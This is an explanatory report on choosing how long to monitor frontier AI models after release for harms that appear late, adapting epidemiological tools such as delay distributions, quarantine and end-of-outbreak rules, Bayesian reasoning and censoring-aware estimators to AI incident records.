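# How long to monitor a frontier AI model after release when harms may be delayed

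## What a monitoring period is and why harms can appear late

Frontier AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Developers test a model before releasing it, but no test covers everything people will later do with it, so developers, governments and researchers keep looking for harm after release. A monitoring period is the time after release during which someone looks for a stated kind of harm with a stated method. The definition includes both the kind of harm and the method because a company that spends a year scanning conversations for requests about weapons, for example, learns very little about whether its users are making worse financial decisions.

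How long the monitoring period should last depends on how long the harm takes to appear, which varies widely. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025), a review of 200 studies, contrasts a made-up medical instruction, which a patient might follow within seconds, with job losses and political polarisation, which build up over months or years. If monitors see no harm in the first month, they have learned something about the model's medical answers but almost nothing about its effect on polarisation.

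### Who can see what

How a developer releases a model determines much of what anyone can observe later. With hosted access, the model runs on the computers of the developer or a cloud company, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. A developer that hosts its model can log requests, block users or withdraw the model. With downloadable weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Restrictions on downloadable models are largely unenforceable, as O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) concede in *Deployment corrections*, a framework for responding to dangers found after release. Some usage data is still available, because many people run these models on rented cloud servers. But when copies run on privately owned machines, the hosts are small and scattered, and Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The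 Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, expect data collection at scale to be difficult.

The same three authors sort information monitors might want into three kinds: where companies have built a model into their products and work, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds gaps in all three. Much of the data on integration comes from surveys and voluntary disclosures, companies record product use inconsistently, and nobody has to contribute to the public incident databases.

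Developers hold the most detailed logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of checking: fast automatic filters screen requests and answers as they pass, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of the accumulated logs look for patterns that both missed. This works best when the harm is visible in the text, and less well when the text looks innocent and the damage happens elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents at generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the cases, and expect that providers may entirely miss harms with diffuse effects. Deployers, meaning the organisations that use a model in their own products or work, are often closer to the consequences. A bank, for example, knows which customers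 lost money, though it may not know that a model was involved.

Outsiders depend mostly on incident databases. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept submissions from the public, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news articles about the same event. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the three and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The companies involved contribute little to this record. They had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that could be matched to securities filings. The databases also favour incidents that attract press attention, which are not necessarily the most frequent or most severe.

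The remaining source is official statistics, such as the US Census Bureau's regular surveys of whether businesses use AI. Such surveys can pick up changes across an economy that no single user would notice, but they do not record which model was responsible.

### Five dates in the life of a harm

Nadia, an invented user, runs a bakery and keeps her own books. A developer releases a model on 10 January. On 2 June, day 143 after release, her accounting software adds the model as an assistant, and she starts asking it about tax. On 30 September, day 263, she files a return with a deduction that the assistant had wrongly listed as allowed, and from then on she owes money and interest. On 14 February, day 400, the tax office writes to her, and her accountant finds the bad advice in her chat history. On 20 May, day 495, a newspaper prints the story and an incident database adds it.

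The dates that matter for monitoring are release, first exposure, start of harm, detection and public report. The 143 days from release to Nadia's first exposure are an adoption delay. The next 120 days are the latency, the time from a person's or group's first exposure to a model until the harm begins. The reporting lag is the time from the start of the harm until it enters a record that monitors can see. For anyone who relies on the public database, the lag is 232 days, with 137 days until detection and another 95 until publication. Someone who watched the database for exactly one year after release would have found nothing, although the harm had begun 102 days earlier.

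The developer might not have done any better. Its logs may have held Nadia's questions since June, but nothing in them looked like an injury. Logs are also eventually deleted. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that operators record their retention policy and every later change to the system, so that investigators can establish what was running when someone alleges harm. If the accounting software had deleted chats after 90 days, the accountant would have found no trace of the advice, and Nadia's loss would probably have been recorded as her own mistake. The detection probability is the chance that someone notices a harm and links it to the model. It is separate from the reporting lag, which describes how late a harm is recorded, because some harms are never recorded.

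Real records seldom contain all five dates. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents. Where they had both dates, the database date was a median of 117 days after the start of the harm, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 5 to 485 days.

The person harmed is often not the user. In a fraud, the delay is measured from the fraudster's first use of the model, which counts as the exposure, though the victim may never use the model. Other fields use the word "latency" more loosely than this report does. *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use and Cancer* (2026) explains that cancer researchers in principle separate an induction period, from exposure until cells turn malignant, from a latency period, which ends when the disease shows or a doctor finds it. In practice they can rarely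 tell the two apart, so they call the whole span "latency". A latency figure taken from that research therefore already includes some of what this report counts as reporting lag.

### Why the harm can come late

The simplest reason harms can appear late is that many people start using AI late. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of US businesses in the Census Bureau's survey used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% did in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau widened its question to cover any business function, which raised the figure to about 18%. On the wider question, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more staff used AI by October 2026, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). So a harm specific to small firms had few chances to occur in 2023 or 2024, however dangerous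 the models were. These figures cover AI as a whole, and a single model can spread much faster, especially as an update to a product that people already use.

The system also changes after release. O'Brien and colleagues point to external tools, new frameworks that turn a model into an agent acting over many steps, automated prompt-writing and the developer's incremental updates. In one of their imagined cases, a company raises the number of requests customers may send per hour after a long period of safe commercial use. Agents that had kept stalling become practical, and journalists later discover that a political group has been using them to destabilise a small country's government. Stein and Dunlop (2024) give more everyday examples in *Safe beyond sale*, where performance may change because someone connects a model to a web browser or because two AI systems interact. A year of monitoring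 without harm may therefore cover only a few weeks of the system as people now use it.

Deliberate misuse takes time because an offender has to discover what the model is good for, work out a method, gather whatever else the plan needs and pick a moment. O'Brien and colleagues list new methods of misuse among the outcomes that take time to develop, but do not estimate how long. Offenders also have good reason to hide what they did, so the latency is followed by a longer reporting lag.

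Some harms accumulate only through repeated use. A person who relies on a model for company or for work may change so gradually that no particular day marks the onset, which is why the five dates don't describe this kind of harm well.

Effects on institutions can take even longer to appear. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The same executives predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, though employees in the same study expected a rise of 0.5%. If the executives are right, a three-year monitoring period would have ended just before the effect appeared.

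### The delay distribution

Epidemiologists have long dealt with uneven delays. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) defines a delay as the time between a primary event, such as infection, and a secondary event, such as the first symptoms. Because delays differ from person to person, a single number describes them poorly. The delay distribution, F(t), gives the share of all eventual cases that have appeared by time t. The table shows ten invented cases of harm from one model, in the order they entered a public record.

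| Case | Months from release to record | Share of cases so far, F(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 6 | 50% |
| 6 | 8 | 60% |
| 7 | 11 | 70% |
| 8 | 15 | 80% |
| 9 | 24 | 90% |
| 10 | 40 | 100% |

Monitoring for twelve months would miss three of the ten cases (F(12) = 70%), even though the average delay is 11.4 months. A percentile is the time by which a chosen share of cases has appeared. Here the 50th percentile is 6 months and the 90th is 24. A monitoring period that ends at a chosen percentile is a percentile window, and quarantine is an example. Charniga and colleagues cite an estimate that, for early COVID-19, 14 days of quarantine would capture 99% of cases.

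With so few cases, a single one can change the high percentiles a lot. Each case in the table counts for 10%, so the 95th percentile is the longest delay, 40 months. If that case had taken 60 months, the 95% window would have been 20 months longer.

The length of a delay also depends on when counting starts. The table counts from release, so each delay is the sum of an adoption delay, a latency and a reporting lag. The average total delay is the sum of the three averages, but percentiles generally don't add up this way. If the three are independent, few cases are slow at every stage, so adding three 95th percentiles usually gives too long a window. Counting from release also hides differences in how long people have been exposed. At month 24, a person who first used the model in month 20 has only four months of exposure.

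Finally, F(t) describes only when cases appear. The same curve fits ten cases or ten thousand, so it cannot by itself show that a harm is absent.

### What "reasonably considered absent" can mean

No one can be certain that a country's cattle are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that certainty would require testing every animal with a test that never errs. Veterinary scientists therefore have to choose between two weaker claims.

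When monitoring finds no harm, one possible conclusion is that the harm probably does not exist. Suppose that 20 of every 100 comparable models cause a certain harm, and that monitoring would detect it in 16 of those 20, with no false alarms. Monitoring would then find nothing in 84 models, 4 of which cause the harm, so a clean result lowers the probability of harm from 20% to about 5%. The 5% depends on the starting figure of 20%, which may be little more than a guess for a new kind of model.

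The other claim sets an upper limit on how frequent the harm can be. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring of atypical scrapie* (2021) gives an example from a disease of sheep and goats. Suppose inspectors test enough animals to have a better than 95% chance of finding a case if at least 10% are infected. If they find none, up to 10% could still be infected. Veterinarians call the chosen threshold, here 10%, the design prevalence. For an AI model with 100 million users, the threshold would have to be far lower, because a harm that affects one user in 100,000 would still affect 1,000 people.

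In practice the two claims often appear together. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (2026), on wild poliovirus in Nigeria, calculates the probability that infection in a region does not exceed a threshold, given that surveillance has found nothing. The researchers had no firm evidence on how much infection would keep the virus circulating, and they set the threshold low because declaring elimination too early would be harmful. Anyone monitoring AI harms would have to make a similar judgement, with a much stricter threshold for a rare catastrophe than for a frequent annoyance.

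An absence of reports so far is not enough to establish either claim. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the first of their six phases of an AI harm "No Evidenced Occurrence", meaning that evidence of the harm is lacking, not that the harm is known to be absent. They argue that incident counts depend on the scale of use and people's readiness to report, as well as on how often harm occurs. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the counts in incident databases as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much goes unreported. When the count is zero, that lower bound doesn't rule out any level of harm. To establish either claim from an empty record, a monitor also needs to know how many people the model has reached and for how long, what share of cases should have appeared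 by now, and how likely each case was to become known.

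## What a period without observed harm proves

A percentile window is long enough to catch the share of cases, p, that the monitor wants to catch. Its length is W = F⁻¹(p), where F(t) is the delay distribution. For the ten invented cases above, F⁻¹(0.9) is 24 months. The formula is easy to apply when F is known, but monitors usually have to estimate F from incomplete records, and somebody has to choose p.

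### Quarantine

On 31 January 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention announced up to 14 days of mandatory quarantine for citizens returning from Hubei, the Chinese province where COVID-19 had broken out. Estimates of the disease's incubation period, the time from infection to first symptoms, were still rough. The incubation period for SARS and MERS, two diseases caused by related viruses, was 2 to 14 days.

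A few weeks later, Lauer, Grantz and colleagues (2020), in *The Incubation Period of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, checked the 14 days against data. They collected public reports of patients in places with no known local spread, where they could usually date the infection from the patient's stay in Wuhan, Hubei's capital. From 181 cases, they estimated that the median incubation period was 5.1 days and that 97.5% of people who develop symptoms do so within 11.5 days (95% confidence interval, 8.2 to 15.6 days).

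Lauer and colleagues' main model was a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the delays follow a bell curve, with a mean of 1.621 and a standard deviation of 0.418. The window is then W = exp(1.621 + 0.418z), where z is 1.645 for a 95% window and 2.326 for a 99% window. These windows are 10.1 and 13.4 days, so 14 days is slightly more than a 99% window. They also calculated how many cases different monitoring periods would miss.

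| Length of monitoring | Missed per 10,000 infected people | Missed per 10,000 people with a 1-in-100 risk |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2,121 | 21.2 |
| 14 days | 101 | 1.0 |
| 21 days | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| 28 days | 1.4 | under 0.1 |

Extending monitoring from 7 to 14 days catches about 2,020 more cases per 10,000 infected people, while extending it from 14 to 28 days catches only about 100 more. Whether those 100 justify two more weeks of quarantine depends on how likely infection was and how much damage a missed case would do. Lauer and colleagues suggest that longer monitoring might be prudent for someone such as a health worker who treated a COVID-19 patient without protective equipment.

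The calculation assumes that infection happens immediately before monitoring begins, which is cautious, because someone infected three days earlier would already be partway through the incubation period. It also assumes that monitors notice every case with symptoms during the window, which is optimistic.

The high percentiles of the incubation period are much less certain than the median. When Lauer and colleagues split their data, the median was 4.8 days for cases detected in mainland China and 5.5 days for the rest, but the 97.5th percentiles were 9.2 and 14.7 days. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of incubation period and serial interval of COVID-19*, found a median of 5.4 days and a 97.5th percentile of 15 days. *Estimation of incubation period distribution of COVID-19 using disease onset forward time* describes an early study that estimated the 95th percentile, 12.5 days,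 from only ten cases. The medians differed by less than a day, but the 97.5th percentiles, which would determine the length of a quarantine, differed by nearly six days. Anyone who sets a monitoring window for an AI harm from a few dozen incidents should expect estimates to differ at least as much.

### Declaring an outbreak over

Quarantine starts from a known exposure, but health authorities declaring an outbreak over have to allow for infections that nobody knows about. For Ebola, the World Health Organization (WHO) waits 42 days after the recovery or safe burial of the last known patient, which is twice the longest accepted incubation period of 21 days. It declared Uganda's outbreak over under this rule on 27 August 2026, after 20 confirmed cases, 15 of them imported from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda*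 (2026). Two months later, Musoke (2026) reported in *Uganda’s Ebola puzzle crosses borders* that cases in Kenya and Nigeria had renewed scrutiny of Uganda's assurances. Accounts of those patients' movements conflict, so the cases don't show that the declaration was wrong. But 42 days without a known new case are evidence only about infections descended from Uganda's known patients, and the virus was still spreading across the border in the Congo.

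The doubling of the incubation period has no theoretical justification, as Nishiura, Miyamatsu and Mizumoto (2016), in *Objective Determination of End of MERS Outbreak, South Korea, 2015*, object. They would declare an outbreak over once the probability of another case falls below a chosen threshold. For each past patient, their method takes the probability p(y) that the patient infects y people in all, and the probability F that any one of those people would have fallen ill by now. Hart, Buckingham and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration*, write the probability that no more cases will come as

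∏ᵢ Σ_y p(y) F(t − τᵢ)^y

where τᵢ is the day on which patient i fell ill. If a patient infected three people, all three must already have fallen ill for that branch to be finished, so F appears three times. The sum averages over the possible numbers of infections, and the product combines all the patients. In South Korea the risk of another case fell below 5% on 21 July 2015 and below 1% two days later. The WHO rule, with a longest incubation period of 14 days for MERS, would have meant waiting until 2 August.

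Hart and colleagues found the formula inaccurate when a few patients cause most infections, because it ignores how many people each patient has already infected. They used a corrected version to re-examine two Ebola outbreaks in the Congo. On the days when the authorities declared them over, the estimated risk of a further case was 0.12% and 0.01%. With a risk threshold of 1%, the authorities could have declared the outbreaks over 12 and 23 days earlier.

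Both calculations assume that every case is detected. Thompson, Morgan and Jalava (2019), in *Rigorous surveillance is necessary for high confidence in end-of-outbreak declarations*, dropped that assumption. They simulated Ebola outbreaks in which some infectious people never report their illness, and counted how often an undetected infection remained after the last known patient. After 42 days without a reported case, confidence that the outbreak was over exceeded 97% if surveillance found every case, but was only 84% if it found 40%, an estimate for Liberia during the West African epidemic of 2013 to 2016. At that lower detection rate, reaching 95% confidence took 62 days, and 99% took 88. To reach 95% by day 42, surveillance had to find at least 79% of cases. WHO declared Liberia free of Ebola four times, and new cases followed the first three declarations.

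Djaafara, Imai and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak*, are more pessimistic. In most of their simulated scenarios, confidence that the outbreak was over was below 46% after 42 days. They recommend a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last patient's first symptoms, followed by 90 days of heightened surveillance. This is hard to reconcile with the tiny risks that Hart and colleagues found. Part of the difference comes from unreported cases and from assumptions about how well hospitals isolate patients. The method may explain another part. Djaafara and colleagues count every simulated run with a case after day 42, and do not describe discarding runs in which monitors would already have seen a new case during the wait. If they kept those runs, their figure understates how much 42 days without a new case prove. The argument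 for the extra 90 days is stronger because it also rests on real flare-ups, which came 51, 68, 78 and 80 days after declarations.

Even 90 days of monitoring would not have covered every route of infection. *Viral RNA persistence and long-term consequences following acute infection*, a review, describes genetic evidence that Guinea's 2021 Ebola outbreak began with a survivor who had carried the virus for about six years. The 21-day maximum incubation period is still right for ordinary infection from a sick person, but the 2021 outbreak started by a rare, slower route with its own delay distribution. No amount of data on ordinary cases would have revealed that route. Similarly, an F(t) built from familiar AI incidents would not reveal harms that arise by an unfamiliar, slower route.

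### How likely the harm still is

For a new AI model, monitors often don't know whether the harm exists at all. Let π be the probability, before monitoring begins, that the model causes it. Take the hardest case, in which the harm, if it exists, will eventually produce a single case. By time t that case has appeared with probability F(t). If it has appeared, monitors notice it and link it to the model with detection probability s. An existing harm therefore leaves the record empty with probability 1 − sF(t), and a harm that doesn't exist always leaves it empty, provided there are no false alarms. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the harm exists despite the empty record:

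π(1 − sF(t)) / (1 − πsF(t))

The numerator is the chance that the harm exists and has escaped notice. The denominator is the total chance of an empty record, (1 − π) + π(1 − sF(t)), which simplifies to 1 − πsF(t). F has to include the delay until a case would be recorded, because otherwise monitors would mistake reporting lag for safety.

With π = 0.2 and F(t) = 0.95, observing no harm lowers the probability of harm from 20% to about 1.2% if detection is perfect, but only to 11.6% if monitors would recognise half of the cases.

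| Share of cases that should have appeared, F(t) | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 19.2% |
| 80% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 18.7% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 11.1% | 18.4% |

The bottom row shows the results for an infinite monitoring period. With s = 0.5, going from a 95% window to an infinite one lowers the probability of harm by half a percentage point. Lowering it from 20% to 5% requires s to be at least 0.79, however long the monitoring lasts. When detection is poor, a monitor therefore gains far more from improving detection than from extending the monitoring period.

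In Thompson and colleagues' simulations of Ebola, a longer wait made up for weak surveillance, because a hidden infection either dies out or passes to other people, any of whom may come to a clinic. A bad tax deduction or a mistaken diagnosis usually doesn't spread, so if the victim never connects it with the model, waiting another year won't help detect it.

Monitors are more likely to detect a harm that produces more cases. If the harm would produce ten cases on average instead of one, with s = 0.5 and F(t) = 0.95 as before, observing no cases would lower the probability of the harm from 20% to about 0.2%. This holds only if each case has its own independent chance of being detected. If hospitals never ask patients whether they consulted a chatbot, for example, they will miss all ten cases for the same reason, so ten cases are hardly more likely to reveal the harm than one.

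A sceptic who begins at 50% instead of 20% ends at 4.8% after a 95% window with perfect detection, and at 34% with s = 0.5. Someone who begins at 1% ends below 1% if monitoring detects no harm. People who disagree about π can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to stop monitoring, even with the same record of no observed harm.

### How many cases there could be

Setting an upper limit on the number of cases avoids the argument over π. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who compile studies of medical treatments, gives the rule of three for studies that report no side effects. If none of n patients had the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is about 3/n. This limit is the frequency r at which there would be a 5% chance that none of the n patients had the side effect. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 for small r gives r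 ≈ ln(20)/n, and ln(20) is about 2.996.

*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a safety study of an inhaled painkiller, used the rule. It planned for 1,250 patients, so that if none had liver trouble, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems in a group that size even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of patients who had not received it. Many AI harms present the same difficulty. People lost money to fraud and made mistakes on their taxes before chatbots existed, so the count of such losses will never be zero, and the rule can apply only to losses that someone has traced to the model.

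In its simple form the rule also assumes that every case has had time to appear and that nobody overlooked one. A Poisson model, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events, removes both assumptions. Let Λ be the expected number of eventual cases. By time t a share F(t) of them has appeared, and monitors have recognised a share s of those, so the expected number in the record is ΛsF(t). The chance that the record is empty is e^(−ΛsF(t)). Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit

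Λ ≈ 3 / (sF(t))

If 95% of cases should have appeared by now (F(t) = 0.95) and monitors detect all of them, an empty record is compatible with up to 3.2 expected cases. If monitors detect only half (s = 0.5), the limit rises to 6.3. The limit is much weaker early in a release. If only a tenth of cases should have appeared and monitors would link only one in a hundred of those to the model, an empty record is compatible with up to 3,000 expected cases.

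*Missing data as data* illustrates the point about detection with burglaries. No reports from 99% of a city's residents is much stronger evidence that there were no burglaries than no reports from 10%. The limit can also make a harm seem more common than it is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule of three can do this for side effects nobody saw in trials. A high limit may mean only that monitors have collected little data, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of the harm.

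### Why common harms show up early

Under the same model, the chance of at least one detection by time t is 1 − e^(−ΛsF(t)), which reaches 95% when F(t) is about 3/(Λs). If Λ is large, F(t) can still be tiny at that point, so monitors need to wait only for the fastest few cases.

Suppose latency follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 6 months, so F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/6) and people who have not yet been harmed face the same risk each month. Suppose also that everyone starts using the model on the day of release, cases enter the record immediately, and monitors recognise one case in ten.

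| Expected eventual cases | Time until a 95% chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 days |
| 100 | 2.1 months |
| 40 | 8.3 months |
| 32 | 16.5 months |
| 20 | never (the chance levels off at 86%) |

A harm that will eventually affect 1,000 people will probably be detectable in the first week, even though the average victim is harmed after six months. If a harm will affect only 32 people, monitors need nearly a year and a half to detect it. A short period without observed harm can therefore rule out a widespread harm of this kind, but it provides little evidence about a rare one, even if the rare one is far more serious.

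The COVID-19 table shows the opposite pattern, in which people at lower risk could safely have a shorter quarantine, because health authorities had a different aim. They already knew that COVID-19 existed and wanted to miss few cases, and there are fewer cases to miss when infection is rarer. A monitor who is trying to find out whether a harm exists needs to see at least one case, which is less likely in a given period if the harm is rare.

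The early warning depends on some cases appearing quickly. An exponential distribution always includes a few that do, but many real delays produce very few cases at first. Under the lognormal curve of Lauer and colleagues, if 10,000 people caught COVID-19 on the same day, on average fewer than one would show symptoms within a day, and about 250 would within 2.2 days. Some AI harms have a minimum delay. If a model gives bad advice about an annual tax return, no case will appear before the filing season, however many people use the model. Someone also has to recognise that AI caused the first case, which is difficult when similar losses happen every day without AI.

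### When people start late

Quarantine and the Ebola rule both count from the end of the last known exposure. Many people first use an AI model after its release, so if the monitoring period is counted from release, a window based on how long harm takes to appear in one user is too short to cover those who start later.

Take the exponential latency again, with a mean of 6 months. The individual 95th percentile is 6 × ln(20), or about 18 months. Now suppose that adoption spreads evenly over the first 12 months. Someone who starts in month a has been exposed for T − a months at time T, so the share of all eventual cases that have appeared is the average of F(T − a) over the starting dates. For any T of at least 12 months, this works out as

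G(T) = 1 − (6/12) × e^(−T/6) × (e^(12/6) − 1)

At 18 months G, the share of all cases that have appeared, is about 84%, well short of the intended 95%. This is because people who started at the end of the first year have had only 6 months, and just 63% of their cases have appeared. G reaches 95% after about 25 months, and about 98% after 30 months, when even the last adopters have had 18 months.

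The shortfall raises the probability of harm much more than the upper limit on expected cases. The probability depends on the share of cases still to come, which is 16% instead of 5%. For a harm with a 20% starting probability, a single eventual case and perfect detection, 18 months without a report therefore leaves a probability of 3.8% instead of 1.2%, about three times as high. The upper limit depends on the share that has already appeared, which is 84% instead of 95%, so it rises only from 3.2 to 3.6 cases.

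Late adoption also delays the early warning. Six months after release, 63% of cases would have appeared if everyone had started on the first day, but only 18% would have appeared if adoption were spread over the year. The pattern of adoption matters too. If the number of new users per month rises steadily from zero over the 12 months, so that most people start in the second half, an 18-month window covers 79% of cases.

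Popular models keep gaining users while they are on sale, so no monitoring window counted from release will cover everyone. A developer that hosts its own model can avoid this problem by counting from each account's first use. Once a group of users has had 18 months of exposure, the 95% figure holds again for that group, regardless of who joins later. For downloadable weights, nobody may know when a given person started, so monitors would have to estimate adoption dates as well as latency.

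## Estimating delays from incomplete records

An invented example shows how incomplete records distort an estimate of the delay distribution. Nine people use one model, and all of them will eventually suffer the same kind of harm. Three start using the model at release, three in month 4 and three in month 8. In each group, the latency from first use to harm is 2 months for one user, 6 for another and 14 for the third. Each harm is recorded as soon as it occurs, and a monitor looks at the data in month 12.

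| User | First use (month) | Harm begins (month) | Latency (months) | Situation in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | harmed |
| B | 0 | 6 | 6 | harmed |
| C | 0 | 14 | 14 | no harm after 12 months |
| D | 4 | 6 | 2 | harmed |
| E | 4 | 10 | 6 | harmed |
| F | 4 | 18 | 14 | no harm after 8 months |
| G | 8 | 10 | 2 | harmed |
| H | 8 | 14 | 6 | no harm after 4 months |
| I | 8 | 22 | 14 | no harm after 4 months |

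The true average latency is 7.3 months. The five harms that have begun by month 12 have an average latency of 3.6 months, about half the true figure.

### Censoring and truncation

Suppose the monitor is the developer, which has a list of all nine accounts and can check on each. It knows that C has gone 12 months without harm, F 8 months, and H and I 4 months each. These four cases are right-censored, meaning they are under observation but have had no event by the end of the data. The developer doesn't know their latencies, but it knows that C's, for example, is longer than 12 months.

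A public incident database would contain only A, B, D, E and G. Its operator wouldn't know that the other four exist. This is right truncation, in which cases enter the data only once the event has happened, so the data leave out long delays altogether.

Dates can also be vague. If the developer surveys its users every four months, it learns only that A's harm began some time in the first four months. Such a case is interval-censored, meaning that the event happened at an unknown time between two known dates. Charniga and colleagues note that epidemiological data almost always have this problem at both the start and the end of the delay, since even an exact date covers 24 hours. The uncertainty is often larger for AI harms, for example when a victim remembers only that he started using a chatbot "in the spring".

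Confusing censoring with truncation, in either direction, gives wrong answers. A developer that drops the unharmed accounts before calculating the average delay turns censored data into truncated data and gets 3.6 months. A database operator who applies a method for censored data to the five known cases treats them as the whole population, and so estimates that 60% of harms begin within 2 months and all within 6, when a third actually take 14.

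### What each case contributes

Analysts usually fit a curve by maximum likelihood. They calculate how probable each observation would be under a given curve, multiply these probabilities together, and pick the curve that makes the product largest. In the table, f(d) is the probability density at a delay of d, s is the date the case began, and T is the date the data end.

| What the monitor knows | Contribution to the likelihood |
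|---|---|
| The harm began after a delay of d | f(d) |
| No harm had begun after a time c | 1 − F(c) |
| The harm began between a and b | F(b) − F(a) |
| The delay was d, and the case is in the data only because the harm began by T | f(d) / F(T − s) |
| The harm began between a and b, with the same truncation | [F(b) − F(a)] / F(T − s) |

Dividing by F(T − s) corrects for the delays that were too long to have been recorded by the cutoff. User G started in month 8, so G could be in the database by month 12 only if the latency was at most 4 months. G's contribution is therefore the probability that the latency is 2 months, given that it is at most 4 months.

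An exponential curve fitted to the five database cases gives a mean of 3.6 months without the correction and about 8.8 months with it. The developer's nine accounts, with the four unharmed users treated as censored, give 9.2 months (46 months of use without harm, divided by five harms). The 8.8- and 9.2-month estimates are both somewhat too high, partly because the invented latencies don't follow an exponential curve. Five truncated cases are also too few to rule out a far longer mean.

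When both dates are vague, the likelihood has to include every possible starting date. *Estimating the duration of RT-PCR positivity for SARS-CoV-2* (2025), a study of how long infected people test positive, sums the probabilities over all possible starting days, treating each day as equally likely. Charniga and colleagues warn that this assumption becomes inaccurate when the uncertain period is long. If use of a model is growing quickly, someone who started using it "in the spring" is more likely to have started in May than in March.

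### Estimating without an assumed curve

Some estimators do not assume a shape for the delay distribution. For right-censored data the standard choice is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It goes through the delays at which harm began, shortest first, and at each one counts how many people were under observation and still unharmed just before. It then multiplies together the shares that escaped:

1 − F(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

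Here nᵢ is the number still unharmed and under observation, and dᵢ is the number whose harm begins at that delay. In the developer's data, nine users reach 2 months and three are harmed then, so 6/9 remain unharmed. Users H and I leave the calculation at 4 months, when their observation ends. Four users reach 6 months, and two of them remain unharmed. The share with a latency above 6 months is therefore 6/9 × 1/2 = 1/3, which is correct. The method assumes that people leave observation for reasons unrelated to the harm. If users close their accounts because a model has harmed them, the estimate will be too optimistic.

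For truncated data, the calculation runs backwards, from the longest delay to the shortest. *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* describes its use on AIDS caused by blood transfusions, where researchers could identify only patients who had already fallen ill. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) give the steps in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*. The first step takes the longest delay in the data, j, and finds the cases that had a delay of at most j and began early enough for a delay of j to be visible. The second calculates the share of those cases with a delay of exactly j. Both steps are then repeated for each shorter delay. In the incident database, A, B, D and E qualify at 6 months, but G started too late. Two of the four had a delay of exactly 6 months, so the method estimates that half of the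 delays up to 6 months are shorter than 6, which is correct. The raw count, three out of five, gives 60%.

The reverse-time estimate depends heavily on a few early cases, because only people who started early can show a long delay. Seaman and colleagues recommend ending the estimate at a delay that a reasonable number of people started early enough to show. The method also assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the starting date, which may be false if the developer updates the model.

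Insurers have long had to estimate claims that are incurred but not yet reported, because they must set money aside for accidents that have happened but have not reached them. Actuaries arrange past claims in a triangle, with one row for each starting period. The five database cases give this one:

| Month of first use | Harmed within 4 months | Within 8 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
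| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | not yet known |
| 8 | 1 | not yet known | not yet known |

Between 4 and 8 months, the two older groups grew from two cases to four, a factor of 2. The oldest group didn't grow between 8 and 12 months, so that factor is 1. The newest group should reach 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 cases, one more than it has now. The additional case is user H. The triangle doesn't predict C, F or I, whose latencies are longer than any in the table. Actuaries usually allow for such late claims with a "tail factor", taken from older data or from judgement. Seaman and colleagues note that a regression on the counts in such a table, with one effect for each starting date and one for each delay, reproduces the reverse-time estimate.

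The Turnbull estimator handles interval-censored data. Suppose the developer surveys each user 4, 8 and 12 months after first use, and B misses the first survey. The developer knows that A, D and G were harmed within 4 months, E between 4 and 8 months, and B at some point in the first 8. The estimator then works as follows:

1. Divide the possible latencies into the stretches among which the data require a choice, here up to 4 months, 4 to 8 months, and over 12 months.
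2. Give each stretch an equal share, one third.
3. Spread each user over the stretches that their answers allow, in proportion to the current shares. B counts half in each of the first two stretches, and H and I count half in each of the last two.
4. Add up the users in each stretch and divide by nine. The shares become 39%, 28% and 33%.
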